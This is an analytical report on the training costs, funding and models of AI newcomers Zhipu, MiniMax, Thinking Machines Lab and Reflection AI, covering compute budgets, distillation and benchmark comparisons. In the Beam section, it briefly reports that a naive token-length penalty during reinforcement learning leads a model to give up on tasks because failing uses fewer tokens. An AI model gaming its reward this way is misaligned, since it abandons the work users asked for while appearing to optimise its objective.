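The estimated training cost ranges from $3.9 million under the most favourable assumptions to $18.2 million under the least favourable. Zhipu may have used different chips from those assumed, and the estimate leaves out everything after the main training run. Still, $18.2 million is under 6 percent of what Zhipu spent on R&D in the first half of 2026, when it was also working on several other models.

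The cost of the later stages of training is harder to estimate. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and learns from the results, and the chips run less efficiently because they spend much of their time generating attempts. Denain and Wu put utilisation for this stage at 5 to 20 percent in their main text but 1 to 10 percent in their appendix, and the same number of operations costs ten times as much at 1 percent as at 10. The difference is becoming more important. Zhipu says it made GLM-5.3 by giving GLM-5.2 another month of this kind of training, without changing its design or size. In Zhipu's own coding tests, the new model completed over 50 percent more tasks.

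To allow for these uncertainties, Denain and Wu repeated the calculation 50,000 times with different values. In each repetition they used the same utilisation figure and price for every model, reasoning that these depend mostly on the market and the period. If the assumed price is too high for one model, it is too high for all of them, so the errors do not cancel out.

### The share that goes to final runs

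| Company | Development compute spending, as Denain and Wu give it | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Zhipu | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |

OpenAI spent about $500 million on final runs for models such as GPT-4.5. The other $4.5 billion went to experiments at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models.

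The $141 million figure for MiniMax needs correcting. It matches what the company spent on training compute in calendar 2024, but Denain and Wu say they used the period from October 2024 to September 2025, when MiniMax's figures add up to $179.9 million. The 22.6 percent share for final runs appears to be based on the larger total. When Denain and Wu remove Hailuo, which they price at $18 million, the share falls by 10.4 percentage points, which implies a total of about $173 million. If the total is $179.9 million, MiniMax spent about $41 million on final runs.

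Hailuo is also the weakest part of the estimate. MiniMax has not published enough about Hailuo 02, its main video model in 2025, to calculate the training compute with confidence. Denain and Wu give a 90 percent range of $5 million to $51 million for its cost. They consider their middle value of $18 million reasonable because Hailuo brought in about a third of MiniMax's revenue, and companies tend to spend more on training models that earn more. That guess is sensible, but the result depends heavily on it. Without Hailuo, MiniMax's share is 12.2 percent, with a 90 percent range of 6.4 to 23.5 percent. This figure is somewhat too low because it excludes Hailuo's final training run but still includes the experiments that led to it.

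Zhipu's share may be too high because its $216 million covers only fees to outside computing services, not the cost of any machines it owns. If Zhipu did part of its research on those machines, it spent more than $216 million on development.

The main finding holds despite these problems, because even if Hailuo cost $51 million, MiniMax would have spent only about 41 percent of its development compute budget on final runs.

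Final training runs account for a larger share of operations than of spending, because chips do less useful work during experiments, which fail, stop for debugging and wait in queues. If MiniMax's final runs reached twice the utilisation of its other work, their 22.6 percent share of spending would correspond to about 37 percent of operations. Anyone who estimates a company's total development effort from the compute of its released models needs to know which share they are using.

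### What a follower can avoid paying

The split matters for newcomers because exploration produces knowledge that can spread. If OpenAI spends $5 billion to find out which $500 million of training is worth doing, a company that learns the answer could in principle get the same models for a tenth of the cost. It could learn from published papers, rumours or former employees, or by studying how the finished model behaves. Just knowing that something is possible also saves money, because the follower can stop looking elsewhere.

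On these figures, a follower could cut its spending by at most a factor of ten. Some of the $4.5 billion bought things that a follower would need as well. It would still have to get its own training software working, and some of its runs would fail. It would also need data. Zhipu describes a system in which one model writes solutions, another reviews them, a computer runs the code to test it, and people then check samples. All of that takes compute before the final run begins, even if the follower knows its rival's methods.

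If followers save on exploration, final runs should take up a larger share of their spending than of the leader's. MiniMax fits this prediction, with a share of 22.6 percent compared with OpenAI's 9.6 percent. Zhipu, at 12.3 percent, does not clearly fit it, and neither does MiniMax once Hailuo is excluded. Denain and Wu rightly conclude that estimates for three companies, with wide margins of error, cannot settle whether followers save on exploration. The estimates also cover different years, as OpenAI's is for 2024 and the other two mostly concern models from 2025.

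The ratio may be a poor test, because a company that saves on experiments a rival has already done can spend the savings on other experiments, and its ratio would then look like the leader's. The absolute amounts are more informative. Zhipu and MiniMax each developed their models with around 4 percent of OpenAI's 2024 compute budget. Part of the difference is because their models were smaller and less capable, and part is probably due to borrowed knowledge, but the accounts don't show how much each contributed.

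### Distillation

A follower can also take training data from the leader through distillation, which means sending the leader's model many questions or tasks and training on its answers. This replaces some of the work of generating and checking data, and it passes on abilities that the leader found through expensive trial and error.

According to Denain and Wu, Anthropic has accused MiniMax of doing this on a large scale, extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude, more than either DeepSeek or Moonshot did. Anthropic is in a good position to know because it can see the traffic on its own service, but it also competes with MiniMax and benefits if customers think MiniMax copies other companies' models. The evidence about Zhipu is much weaker. Andon Labs, which tests AI models, found that Zhipu's GLM-5 often identifies itself as Claude. Denain and Wu give this little weight, because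 GLM-5 could have learned to do so from the many texts on the web that Claude has written.

If Anthropic's count of 13 million exchanges is right, Claude's answers would have cost about $390,000, assuming 2,000 output tokens per exchange and a price of $15 per million tokens. Answers ten times as long would have cost just under $4 million, or about 2 percent of MiniMax's yearly spending on compute for development.

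Twenty-six billion tokens is also a small quantity, less than a thousandth of the data that Zhipu appears to have used for GLM-5.3-Flash. Distillation on this scale could therefore not replace the main training run. It would be most useful afterwards, for teaching a model that already has broad knowledge how to carry out tasks. A follower still needs the chips and data to train a capable base model, which account for much of the cost of a final run.

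### How far behind they are

Zhipu reports that over six versions, from GLM-4.6 to GLM-5.3, its models rose from 32 to 60 points on the Artificial Analysis index in the roughly 11 months to August 2026. The cost per task stayed at around $0.20. The index changed its scale in September, so GLM-5.3's 60 can't be compared with the 58 that Claude Opus 5.5 scored on the new scale. GLM-5.3 scored 45 on the new scale in a comparison that the electronics maker Xiaomi cited in September for its own new model. That placed it near the top of the open-weight models and 13 points behind Claude.

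On narrower tests, the gap can disappear. Zhipu says its model scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, a test of cybersecurity skills, and beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On a related test of exploiting software flaws, the model came third behind those two. Zhipu reported these scores itself and had a strong incentive to choose tests on which it does well. MiniMax likewise describes its models' performance as frontier-level. Its newest language model, M3, came out in the first half of 2026.

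Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models are about four months behind the best models of any kind in 2026. Zhipu announced in *推出GLM-5.2* (2026) that it would release GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and modify it. Epoch AI's estimate is based on the best open-weight model available at a given date, whoever made it, so an individual company is often further behind. The lag is also measured from the day a leading model becomes public, and the leading companies may have better unreleased models.

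Such a short lag fits the idea that knowledge spreads quickly and that followers pay less for it. The lag alone is not enough to tell how the knowledge spreads, since a company that distilled Claude and one that found the same methods independently could catch up equally fast. The short lag also helps the next entrant, because a start-up that downloads GLM-5.2 gets the result of Zhipu's final training run, and of the experiments before it, without paying for either.

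## Thinking Machines Lab: a large first round, a model and the loss of founders

Thinking Machines Lab built its first product on open-weight models that other companies had trained, and released a large model of its own nine months later. Mira Murati founded the company in February 2025, a few months after leaving OpenAI. It raised $2 billion that July and has since lost many of the people who helped it raise the money.

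### What investors paid for

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz led the $2 billion round, which valued the company at $12 billion, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia and Mira Murati's Thinking Machines Lab announce long-term AI partnership*. Nvidia, its competitor AMD, Cisco and the trading firm Jane Street also invested, according to The Tribune's *Thinking Machines unveils Inkling 2 Small model with 594 billion parameters*. The company had no product yet, so the investors were mostly paying for the team. It included the chief scientist, John Schulman, who co-founded OpenAI and came from Anthropic, and Lilian Weng, a former vice president at OpenAI, according to Observer's *Mira Murati Unveils Her Startup’s A.I. Model in First Interview Since OpenAI* (2026).

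Later funding is less clear. In November 2025 the company was reportedly seeking another $5 billion, according to Built In's *Meet Thinking Machines Lab*. In March 2026 Nvidia made a second investment of undisclosed size. According to The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions*, the company later discussed a round of $1 billion or more with investors, who would value it at no less than $40 billion, not counting the new money. In September, *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise* (Dina, 2026) cited The Information for a higher figure of $5 billion to $6 billion, about half of it from Nvidia.

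By 9 November, the company was reported to be raising $5 billion at a $40 billion valuation, in a round led by the venture firm Accel. *Инвесторы удвоили ставку на Thinking Machines Lab* (2026), which summarises a Business Insider report, says the round was due to close that month and that neither the company nor Accel would comment. Until one of them confirms the round, the first $2 billion is the only large sum that is well documented.

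### Tinker

The company launched its first product, Tinker, in October 2025, according to tportal's *Nvidia uložila u startup Mire Murati, morat će kupovati čipove od njih*. Tinker is a service for fine-tuning, which means giving a finished model further training on a narrower task. A customer picks a base model and supplies either examples with correct answers or a task and a way to score attempts, and Tinker trains the model. Using it still takes considerable expertise. Built In names researchers at Princeton, Stanford and Berkeley among its early users.

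In a July 2026 demonstration, Thinking Machines Lab asked its model, Inkling, to fine-tune itself to answer without the letter "e". Inkling wrote the training job, ran it on Tinker, the company's fine-tuning service, and checked the result in about 27 minutes. This was a toy task, but it shows how little compute fine-tuning can need. Tinker gave the company a product to sell while it was still learning to train a large model. Tinker's revenue is not public.

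### Inkling

The company released Inkling, an open-weight model with 975 billion parameters, on 15 July 2026. This was about 17 months after the company's founding, whereas xAI had released its first Grok within a year of starting. Inkling has a mixture-of-experts design, in which each of many layers contains many small networks, called experts, and the model selects only a few of them to process each token. Each token therefore uses only 41 billion parameters, about 4 percent of the total.

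Thinking Machines Lab says it trained Inkling from scratch on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video, though the expert layers largely follow the published design of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model. After the main training run, the company also trained Inkling on material written by other open-weight models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. This is a form of distillation, though from models that anyone can download, and the company says it took only a small fraction of the compute. Most of the later training was reinforcement learning, with more than 30 million attempts at tasks.

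Some of the design is less common. Raschka, a researcher who writes about model architectures, points to short convolutions, which mix each token with its neighbours, and to an unusual way of tracking how far apart tokens are. The company has published these details and the model, so rivals can copy what works. It has disclosed much less about its training data. Willison (2026), in *Inkling*, found almost nothing of interest in the training-data documentation and thought the model card, which describes the model and its tests, was much shorter than usual for an American laboratory.

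The company said at the launch that Inkling was not the strongest model available, open or closed. Its own comparison supports this:

| Test | Inkling | Kimi K2.5 | GLM-5.2 | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions, text only) | 29.7% | 29.4% | 40.1% | 53.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 87.2% | 87.9% | 89.5% | 92.6% |
| SWE-bench Pro (software repairs) | 54.3% | 50.7% | 62.1% | 80.0% |
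| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (work on a command line) | 63.8% | 51.3% | 82.7% | 84.6% |
| MCP Atlas (use of software tools) | 74.1% | 64.0% | 77.8% | 83.3% |

The first two rows are scores from Artificial Analysis. The others mix the company's own tests with figures that rivals published, so small differences there mean little. Inkling roughly matched Kimi K2.5 on the exam questions and beat it on the practical tasks, but it trailed GLM-5.2 on all five tests. GLM-5.2 came from Zhipu, a Chinese company that spent roughly $216 million on development compute in a year, while Thinking Machines, an American company, had $2 billion.

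Inkling did better with sound. On VoiceBench, a test of spoken instructions, it scored 91.4 percent, close to the 94.3 percent of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Audio matters to the company because it is also building what it calls interaction models, a kind of product that coding benchmarks do not measure. These models take in audio, video and text continuously and can respond without waiting for a prompt. Inkling is supposed to do the slower reasoning behind them.

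### Faster progress after the first model

*Introducing Inkling-Small*, which Thinking Machines Lab published on 30 July, describes a model with 276 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active at a time. The model came close to Inkling on many tests, which the company attributes to better training data and a better recipe. As one would expect of a smaller model, it did worse on factual recall. A preview version scored 20.9 percent on SimpleQA Verified, against Inkling's 43.9 percent. But achieving similar reasoning with less than a third of Inkling's active parameters suggests that the team had learned a lot from its first attempt.

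The second generation followed in November. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) reports that the new model scored 31 on the Artificial Analysis index, far above the company's earlier models. If that score is on the scale the index adopted in September, Inkling 2 Small was 14 points behind GLM-5.3 and 27 behind Claude Opus 5.5.

The gap was narrower on some coding tests. In a test of making GPU programs run faster, Inkling 2 Small solved an average of 54 out of 69 tasks, compared with 60 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 63 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The company picked these tests, but the results include several rival models that beat its own. According to The Tribune, the new model does not accept audio, unlike the first Inkling, and the company says it is wordy and sometimes picks the wrong tool.

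On 20 November the company released a much smaller model, Inkling 2 Mini, which passes each token through some of its layers three times. According to Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling 2 Mini, Cutting-edge Performance for your Local Setup* (2026), this makes it behave like a model with more than its roughly 26 billion parameters.

### What Inkling cost to train

Inkling's main training run used roughly 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, based on the rule of thumb from the first section (6 × 4.1 × 10¹⁰ active parameters × 4.5 × 10¹³ tokens). That is more than three times the estimate for GLM-5.3-Flash, but about a fiftieth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4.

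The run would cost about $28 million (range $13 million to $62 million) under the same price and speed assumptions as for GLM-5.3-Flash. Those assumptions are for H800 chips, but the company used Nvidia's newer GB300 systems, which are faster and more expensive, so the estimate is only a guide.

If its 30 million attempts averaged 20,000 tokens each, reinforcement learning took about 2 percent as much computation as the main run. Producing a token takes about two operations per active parameter and learning from it takes about six, so the total is 30 million × 20,000 × 8 × 4.1 × 10¹⁰, or about 2 × 10²³ FLOP. Even if the chips worked at a fifth of the main run's efficiency, reinforcement learning would add only about 10 percent to the cost. Attempts several times as long would raise that added cost in proportion.

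So the final run for Inkling probably used at most about 3 percent of the first round. If final runs made up 10 to 23 percent of the company's development compute, as Denain and Wu estimate for OpenAI and MiniMax, the central estimate of $28 million implies a total of roughly $120 million to $290 million, which the company could have afforded several times over. A lack of money for chips therefore probably did not hold Inkling back. A new team had to build its training software, collect data and find out which methods worked, and more money can speed up that work only to a limited extent.

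### The gigawatt agreement

The company has agreed to use far more compute. On 10 March 2026, Thinking Machines Lab (2026) and Nvidia announced a multi-year partnership to deploy at least one gigawatt of Vera Rubin systems, the generation after the chips that trained Inkling. They will use the systems to train models and serve customers, and will jointly design software and hardware for this work. Axios' *Mira Murati locks in massive Nvidia compute deal* (2026) reports that the company "committed to use" the gigawatt, a scale that only the largest laboratories had approached.

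None of this capacity was due to run before 2027. The two companies set "early next year" as their target for deployment, which The Decoder takes to mean the start, so the full gigawatt could come much later. The companies announced no price or site and did not say who would pay for the buildings or the electricity. Bloomberg's *Nvidia to Invest in Thinking Machines Lab and Supply AI Chips* (2026) confirms that Nvidia also kept the terms of its investment private. Wilson Sonsini (2026), the start-up's law firm, advised it on both the partnership and the investment, but outsiders cannot tell whether one depended on the other.

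Epoch AI's figures for xAI's Memphis campus, $48.7 billion for 1.29 gigawatts, work out to about $38 billion of capital per gigawatt. Thinking Machines Lab's first round would pay for about 5 percent of a gigawatt. Adding the reported $5 billion would raise that to 18 or 19 percent, if the company spent nothing on anything else.

If the company rents the systems, it would not need all the capital at the start. Spread over five years, $38 billion comes to about $7.5 billion a year, before interest, electricity, staff or any profit for the owner. At that rate the new $5 billion would last eight months. Market rents can be much higher. A gigawatt at Memphis holds about 520,000 chips, which would rent for about $24 billion a year at the price Anthropic first agreed to pay SpaceX. Vera Rubin systems are newer and will have different prices, but even with any plausible adjustment, $7 billion would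 not pay for a gigawatt for long.

The company will therefore have to take the capacity in stages, raise much more money, find customers who will pay for the capacity, or get a supplier to finance it. If Nvidia provides half of the new round, it will invest $2.5 billion to $3 billion and may sell the company several times that amount in chips. Such supplier financing is weaker evidence of the start-up's prospects than the same sum from an investor with nothing to sell.

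The agreement also provides far more power than anything the company has trained so far would require. At the H800 speed assumed above, 10,000 chips would finish Inkling's main run in about 52 days. At the Memphis campus's power use per chip, they would draw about 19 megawatts, or 2 percent of a gigawatt. The company says that future models will use more compute at every stage, but it will need either far larger models or far more customers to use a full gigawatt. xAI had a larger business and still left more than half of Colossus idle in 2025.

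### Who left

Observer reports that Murati rejected Meta's $1 billion offer to buy the company in mid-2025 and that Meta then began recruiting her staff aggressively. The sum is puzzling because investors valued the company at $12 billion that July. Meta may have made the offer before investors agreed on that price, or the reported figure may be wrong.

Co-founder Andrew Tulloch left for Meta in October 2025 for what the company called personal reasons. By June 2026 Meta had hired five of the founding members, most recently Joshua Gross, who now leads engineering teams in Meta's Superintelligence Labs.

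OpenAI hired some of Thinking Machines Lab's most senior people. On 14 January 2026 Murati announced that her company had "parted ways" with Barret Zoph, a co-founder and its chief technology officer. The same day, OpenAI announced that Zoph was coming back, along with Sam Schoenholz and another co-founder, Luke Metz, and said it had been arranging this for weeks. Murati's wording implies that her company ended the relationship, and OpenAI's implies that Zoph was already planning to leave, though both could be true.

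The departures continued after Inkling. Several leading engineers left in the months before November 2026, according to *Инвесторы удвоили ставку на Thinking Machines Lab*, which attributes this to much higher pay offers from competitors.

### A company whose main asset can resign

A laboratory with no product is worth little more than its cash and the expected work of its staff. The staff can leave for a competitor, because California does not enforce contracts that forbid it. When Meta could not buy Thinking Machines Lab, it could still hire the people it wanted one at a time, without paying the company's investors anything. The employees who left took their experience and their knowledge of what the company had already tried, which may help their new employers avoid repeating failed experiments.

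The departures may also have made it harder to raise money. If the reports of November 2025 and November 2026 are both right, the company took about a year to raise $5 billion, and Zoph and his colleagues left two months into the search. But investors may equally have thought the price too high, or the company may have chosen to wait until it had a model to show.

Later events suggest that the company depended less on particular founders than its first round implied. Soumith Chintala, who had come from Meta, replaced Zoph, and Schulman was still chief scientist in June. Nvidia signed the gigawatt agreement eight weeks after the January departures. The company released Inkling six months after the departures and a much stronger successor less than four months after that. Accel, which unlike Nvidia does not sell chips, was reportedly ready to lead a round at more than three times the 2025 valuation.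 The company keeps its code, data, chips and trained models when someone resigns, and each new model adds to them.

Inkling might still have appeared earlier or scored higher if the original team had stayed, and its second generation remains well behind the leaders. The departures probably hurt the field as a whole less than they hurt the company, because the people who left went on building large models at Meta and OpenAI, with more chips than Thinking Machines Lab could offer them in 2026.

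## Reflection AI: an open model trained on rented chips

Reflection AI, another American newcomer, rents chips from SpaceX for $150 million a month. Over the full lease, the rent would exceed the total Reflection has reportedly raised. The chips were already running when Reflection rented them, and it released the weights of its first model, Beam, less than four months later. The chips that Thinking Machines Lab signed for will not be running before 2027.

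### From coding agents to open models

Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou left Google DeepMind in early 2024 to found Reflection, and spent the first year on agents that write software. Their coding agent, Asimov, ran on other companies' models, according to FutureSearch, a forecasting company. Reflection operated in secret until March 2025, when it launched publicly with $130 million in funding at a valuation of about $545 million.

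Six months later it was negotiating to raise about $1 billion at a valuation of up to $5.5 billion, according to CNA's *Nvidia-backed Reflection AI eyes $5.5 billion valuation as AI runs hot*. It ended up raising $2 billion at a valuation of $8 billion. Reflection AI's *Building Frontier Open Intelligence* (2025) announced the funding and a larger plan, to build open-weight models at the frontier. The company had not yet released a large model of its own. It said it had built the software to train one, and it had hired people who had worked on Google's PaLM and Gemini models.

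The next round is less certain. FutureSearch puts it at roughly $2.5 billion in March 2026, at a valuation of $25 billion before the new money, which brings the total raised to about $4.6 billion. Reflection AI's website lists an April CNBC interview in which Laskin confirmed that the round had closed. But Business Standard's *Nvidia in talks to deepen investment in or acquire AI startup Reflection*, a Reuters report from October, cites the same interview for the claim that the company was still raising the money. The round probably closed, since Reflection later signed leases it could not otherwise have afforded for long. Its staff grew from about 60 in the autumn of 2025 to about 230 in July 2026.

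### A lease longer than the money

Reflection announced the lease on 22 June 2026. It got immediate access to Nvidia's GB300 chips at Colossus II and agreed to pay from 1 July 2026 through 2029, according to CNA's *AI startup Reflection signs computing power deal with SpaceX* (2026), which cites CNBC for the terms. The 42 monthly payments of $150 million total $6.3 billion.

Reflection's reported $4.6 billion would cover at most about 31 of the 42 months' rent at Colossus II, because the company has other expenses and had already spent some of the money before July. In July it also agreed to buy $1 billion of capacity from Nebius, a cloud company, which leaves enough for 24 months at Colossus II. Assuming each of its 230 employees costs $1 million a year, the money lasts about 21 months. If the 2026 round did not close, Reflection had raised only $2.13 billion, or 14 months' rent.

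Reflection's firm commitment under the $6.3 billion lease was for about six months, or $900 million, because either side can end the lease with 90 days' notice after the first three months. Reflection can leave if it runs short of money, but SpaceX can also take the chips back if it finds a better use for them. A laboratory that plans to train a large model for several months has to accept that risk or shorten its runs.

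Nvidia has an interest on both sides of the lease. It sold SpaceX the chips, and according to Constantin's *SpaceX Reflection AI deal* (2026), it had invested about $800 million in Reflection. That investment would pay for a little over five months of rent.

### What the rent buys

The published terms give a price but no number of chips. Google's lease of about 110,000 chips from SpaceX, which The Tech Portal also describes, offers a way to estimate it. The calculation starts from Google's price of about $8,360 per chip per month:

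1. If Reflection pays the same price, $150 million rents about 18,000 chips.
2. Over 90 days, 18,000 chips provide 18,000 × 90 × 86,400 = 1.4 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds.
3. A GB300's peak speed is about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic Reflection used, so the most they could do is 3.15 × 10²⁶ FLOP.
4. The actual total is that figure multiplied by the share of peak speed that the run achieves.

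The first step is the weakest, because at the price Anthropic first agreed to pay, the same rent would cover about 39,000 chips, though Anthropic's were probably older. Ninety days is also an assumption, and happens to be the longest run Reflection could be sure of finishing if SpaceX gave notice on the first day.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which Reflection published after releasing the model, gives figures from the company's first large training run. The chips averaged 18 percent of peak speed while they were training. But only 77 percent of the elapsed time went into progress that the final model kept, so the effective average over the whole run was about 14 percent of peak.

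| Assumed speed | Share of peak | FLOP in 90 days | Compared with Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam's whole main run | 14% | 4.4 × 10²⁵ | 9% |
| Beam's main run at its best | 19% | 6.1 × 10²⁵ | 12% |
| Top of Denain and Wu's range for ordinary training | 35% | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | 22% |
| Nvidia's record | 73% | 2.3 × 10²⁶ | 46% |

The comparison uses Epoch AI's estimate of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 4. The last row is an upper limit rather than a forecast, because NVIDIA reached 1,648 trillion operations a second per chip on only 256 chips, with its own engineers tuning the software and probably with lower-precision arithmetic, which is faster.

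The leased chips could support a training run of about 10²⁶ FLOP if Reflection's engineers get much better at using them, and about half that if they do not. Even the larger run would use less than a quarter of the compute that xAI is thought to have used for Grok 4, released in July 2025. Matching Grok 4's training compute would take over 400 days with the chips running at 35 percent of peak speed. Newer methods may get more from each operation, so a smaller run in 2026 would not necessarily produce a worse model than Grok 4, but rivals can use better methods too.

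A 90-day run would cost about $450 million in rent and take up a quarter of the year. That quarter is close to the share of development spending that Denain and Wu estimated went to MiniMax's final runs, and much more than the share for OpenAI's. Reflection could probably afford one such run a year and still have a normal amount of compute for experiments, if it can keep paying the rent.

### How Reflection trained Beam

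Beam used far less than this. It has 501 billion parameters, with 23.4 billion active per token, and Reflection trained it on 23.8 trillion tokens. The usual rule of thumb gives 6 × 2.34 × 10¹⁰ × 2.38 × 10¹³ = 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the main run. Multiplying the number of chips by the running time and the achieved speed gives 3.6 × 10²⁴, which is within about 10 percent. Beam's training compute is therefore roughly the same as the estimate for Zhipu's GLM-5.3-Flash and less than a third of the one for Inkling.

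Before the main run, Reflection tested possible changes on a series of smaller models, with about 300 million to 6 billion active parameters. For the existing recipe, it fitted a curve that relates compute to the model's error. It then used the curve to work out how much compute the old recipe would need to match the new one:

compute efficiency = compute the old recipe would need ÷ compute the new recipe used

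A change scores 1.10 if it needs 100 units of compute to match a result that used to take 110. Reflection treated scores within 5 percent of 1 as noise, and adopted a change only if the gain held up across model sizes. The overall design still borrows heavily from others. The model's expert layers largely follow DeepSeek's published work, as Inkling's do, and Reflection's training software started from Nvidia's open-source Megatron.

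The main run took 21.9 days on 6,144 chips. It stopped and recovered 103 times, and a typical restart lost about an hour because the chips were slow to return to full speed. For the last fifth of the run, Reflection restarted with a set of fixes, and the share of time spent on lasting progress rose from 73 to 92 percent. At that rate and the best speed it reached, the whole run would have taken about two weeks. Inexperience adds to a newcomer's chip rental bill, but it should add less on the next run.

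Reinforcement learning used about 10,500 chips for four weeks, more chips than the main run. That is 7.1 million chip-hours, compared with 3.2 million for the main run. For each chip that updated the model, four or five others generated attempts for the model to learn from. Beam made more than 100 million attempts, at roughly four chip-minutes each. If each of Inkling's 30 million attempts took the same chip time, its reinforcement learning used about a fifth as many chip-hours as its main run, twice the 10 percent allowed for in the previous section.

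At Google's price of about $11.50 per chip per hour, the two stages of Beam's training would cost about $118 million, less than one month's rent at Colossus II. Reflection paid SpaceX $450 million for July, August and September alone, so most of the rented capacity must have gone to other things, such as experiments, data, evaluation or the next model. Some of Beam's training may also have taken place elsewhere, since GMI Cloud had agreed to supply chips for training too. According to FutureSearch, The Information has reported that Reflection plans a larger model for early 2027.

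### Fewer tokens per task

Reflection previewed Beam on 5 October and released the weights on 16 October under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use and modification. Reflection's main claim is that Beam reasons about as well as Zhipu's GLM-5.2 with a quarter to a third of the inference compute.

Reflection got its model to use fewer tokens partly by penalising long answers during reinforcement learning. Antonoglou, the chief technology officer, told Marshall (2026), in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*, that doing this naively produces a model that gives up, since not solving a task takes fewer tokens than solving it. His remedy was a very large amount of reinforcement learning, so that the model learned to be both correct and brief. Reflection says scores were still rising when the run ended.

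The comparison with GLM-5.2 rests on a simple formula:

inference compute = 2 × active parameters × average tokens generated

GLM-5.2 has 40 billion active parameters, 1.7 times as many as Beam. If the claim is right, slightly less than half of Beam's advantage comes from having fewer active parameters, and the rest from using about half as many tokens. Help Net Security's *Reflection's Beam trails top open models on coding tests* (2026) points out that the formula leaves out attention and serving overhead, as well as the processing of prompts, which can be long when an agent works through a large codebase.

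Marshall notes that Reflection's chart of scores against tokens also leaves out DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Buyers would most want to see that comparison, because DeepSeek's model has only 16 billion active parameters and scores higher on most tests. Artificial Analysis gave Reflection's claim some outside support, saying early signs pointed to unusually low token use for a model of Beam's ability. But Reflection had not set a price for its own service at the release, so customers could not yet check whether using fewer tokens would lower their bills.

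### Beam against the Chinese models

| Test | Beam | Inkling | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Kimi K3 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 23.4 billion | 41 billion | 40 billion | 40 billion | 104 billion | 16 billion |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (work on a command line) | 80.1% | 63.8% | 81.0% | 88.2% | 88.3% | 90.6% |
| DeepSWE 1.1 (software engineering) | 43.3% | – | 44.0% | 61.0% | 68.0% | 74.2% |
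| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 36.0% | 29.7% | 40.5% | 42.3% | 46.9% | 39.1% |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 90.6% | 87.2% | 91.2% | 91.7% | 93.5% | 90.9% |
| AutomationBench (office tasks across several programs) | 39.3% | – | 26.2% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 54.8% |

These figures come from the *Beam Model Technical Report*. Some scores for rival models differ slightly from those in the previous section because different people ran the tests. Beam beat Inkling on all three tests in the table that have scores for both, with a little over half as many active parameters. It was close to GLM-5.2 on most tests and well ahead on office tasks. But Zhipu had already replaced GLM-5.2 with GLM-5.3, which beat Beam on every test in the table. On another test, made up of questions about how a large body of code works, Beam scored 31.8 percent, about half of GLM-5.3's 61 percent.

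Beam scored 30 on the Artificial Analysis index, tenth among open-weight models. The fifth-ranked model overall scored 54, according to FutureSearch's *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence*, and the best open-weight model, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, scored 46.

Artificial Analysis has since changed the scale again. On the new scale, FutureSearch puts Beam at about 17.7, Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling 2 Small at about 30.6, and the open-weight leader, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 46.5. The 31 that Thinking Machines Lab announced for Inkling 2 Small is evidently on this scale, so it isn't comparable with the September scores in the previous section. Inkling 2 Small was about 16 points behind the best open-weight model and 13 ahead of Beam, which was only a few weeks older.

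### Who needs an American open model

Reflection argues that its customers need control over a model more than they need a high-ranking one. A company that depends on a closed model cannot inspect it, change it freely or keep running it if the supplier withdraws it. Laskin says in Constantin's *Reflection's first open-weight model, Beam, aims at China's GLM-5.2* (2026) that people can own intelligence only if it is open. The company also makes the political argument that if the best models stay closed, a few laboratories will control the money, chips and researchers needed to build AI, and nobody else will be able to catch up. It adds that outside researchers can find the risks in an open model more easily.

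Governments have shown interest in American open-weight models. The Trump administration's AI action plan says open-weight models could become global standards and calls for American ones, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia discusses boosting Reflection investment, computing deal*. In 2026 Reflection signed agreements with the US Department of Energy, covering 17 national laboratories, and with the Pentagon, for use on classified networks. It also joined a US-brokered plan for AI infrastructure in South Korea, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia-backed Reflection unveils open AI model to rival Chinese models*. An agency that won't use Chinese models and has to run its model on its own machines may accept Reflection's even though it ranks tenth.

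But openness alone does not set Beam apart. Zhipu released GLM-5.2 under an equally permissive licence, and DeepSeek and Moonshot also publish their weights. Beam is also American, but so are other open models. Thinking Machines Lab and Nvidia had already released large open-weight models, and Meta released a larger one the day before Beam came out. So even among customers who rule out Chinese models, Beam has to compete on quality and price.

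Earning money from a model that anyone can download is also hard. More than 40 partners supported Beam at its launch, including Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud businesses, according to PYMNTS's *Nvidia and Reflection Make Open Models Enterprise-Ready*. They help Beam reach customers, but those that host it can charge for running it without sending the customer to Reflection. DeepSeek and MiniMax cut their prices around the time of Beam's launch. None of the government agreements has a published price. FutureSearch expects Reflection's revenue to be running at only about $60 million a year at the end of 2027, with a range of $5 million to $380 million, compared with rent of $1.8 billion a year.

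Reflection therefore needs investors to keep funding it, and they are likely to care how its models rank even if some customers do not. FutureSearch gives Reflection an 11 percent chance of having the top open-weight model at any point before 2028. Such forecasts are rough. FutureSearch's middle estimate for Beam's release was late January 2027, but Beam came out more than three months earlier, in October, which was just inside the forecast's range.

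Nvidia may provide the money. In October the Financial Times reported early talks about Nvidia investing more in Reflection, buying it, or hiring its staff and licensing its technology. Bloomberg's source also described a possible deal for computing power. More chips or cash from Nvidia could let Reflection keep training models beyond the 21 to 31 months that its reported capital would cover. If Nvidia bought Reflection, Beam's published weights would remain free to use, but Nvidia would decide whether Reflection's team trained a larger open model.

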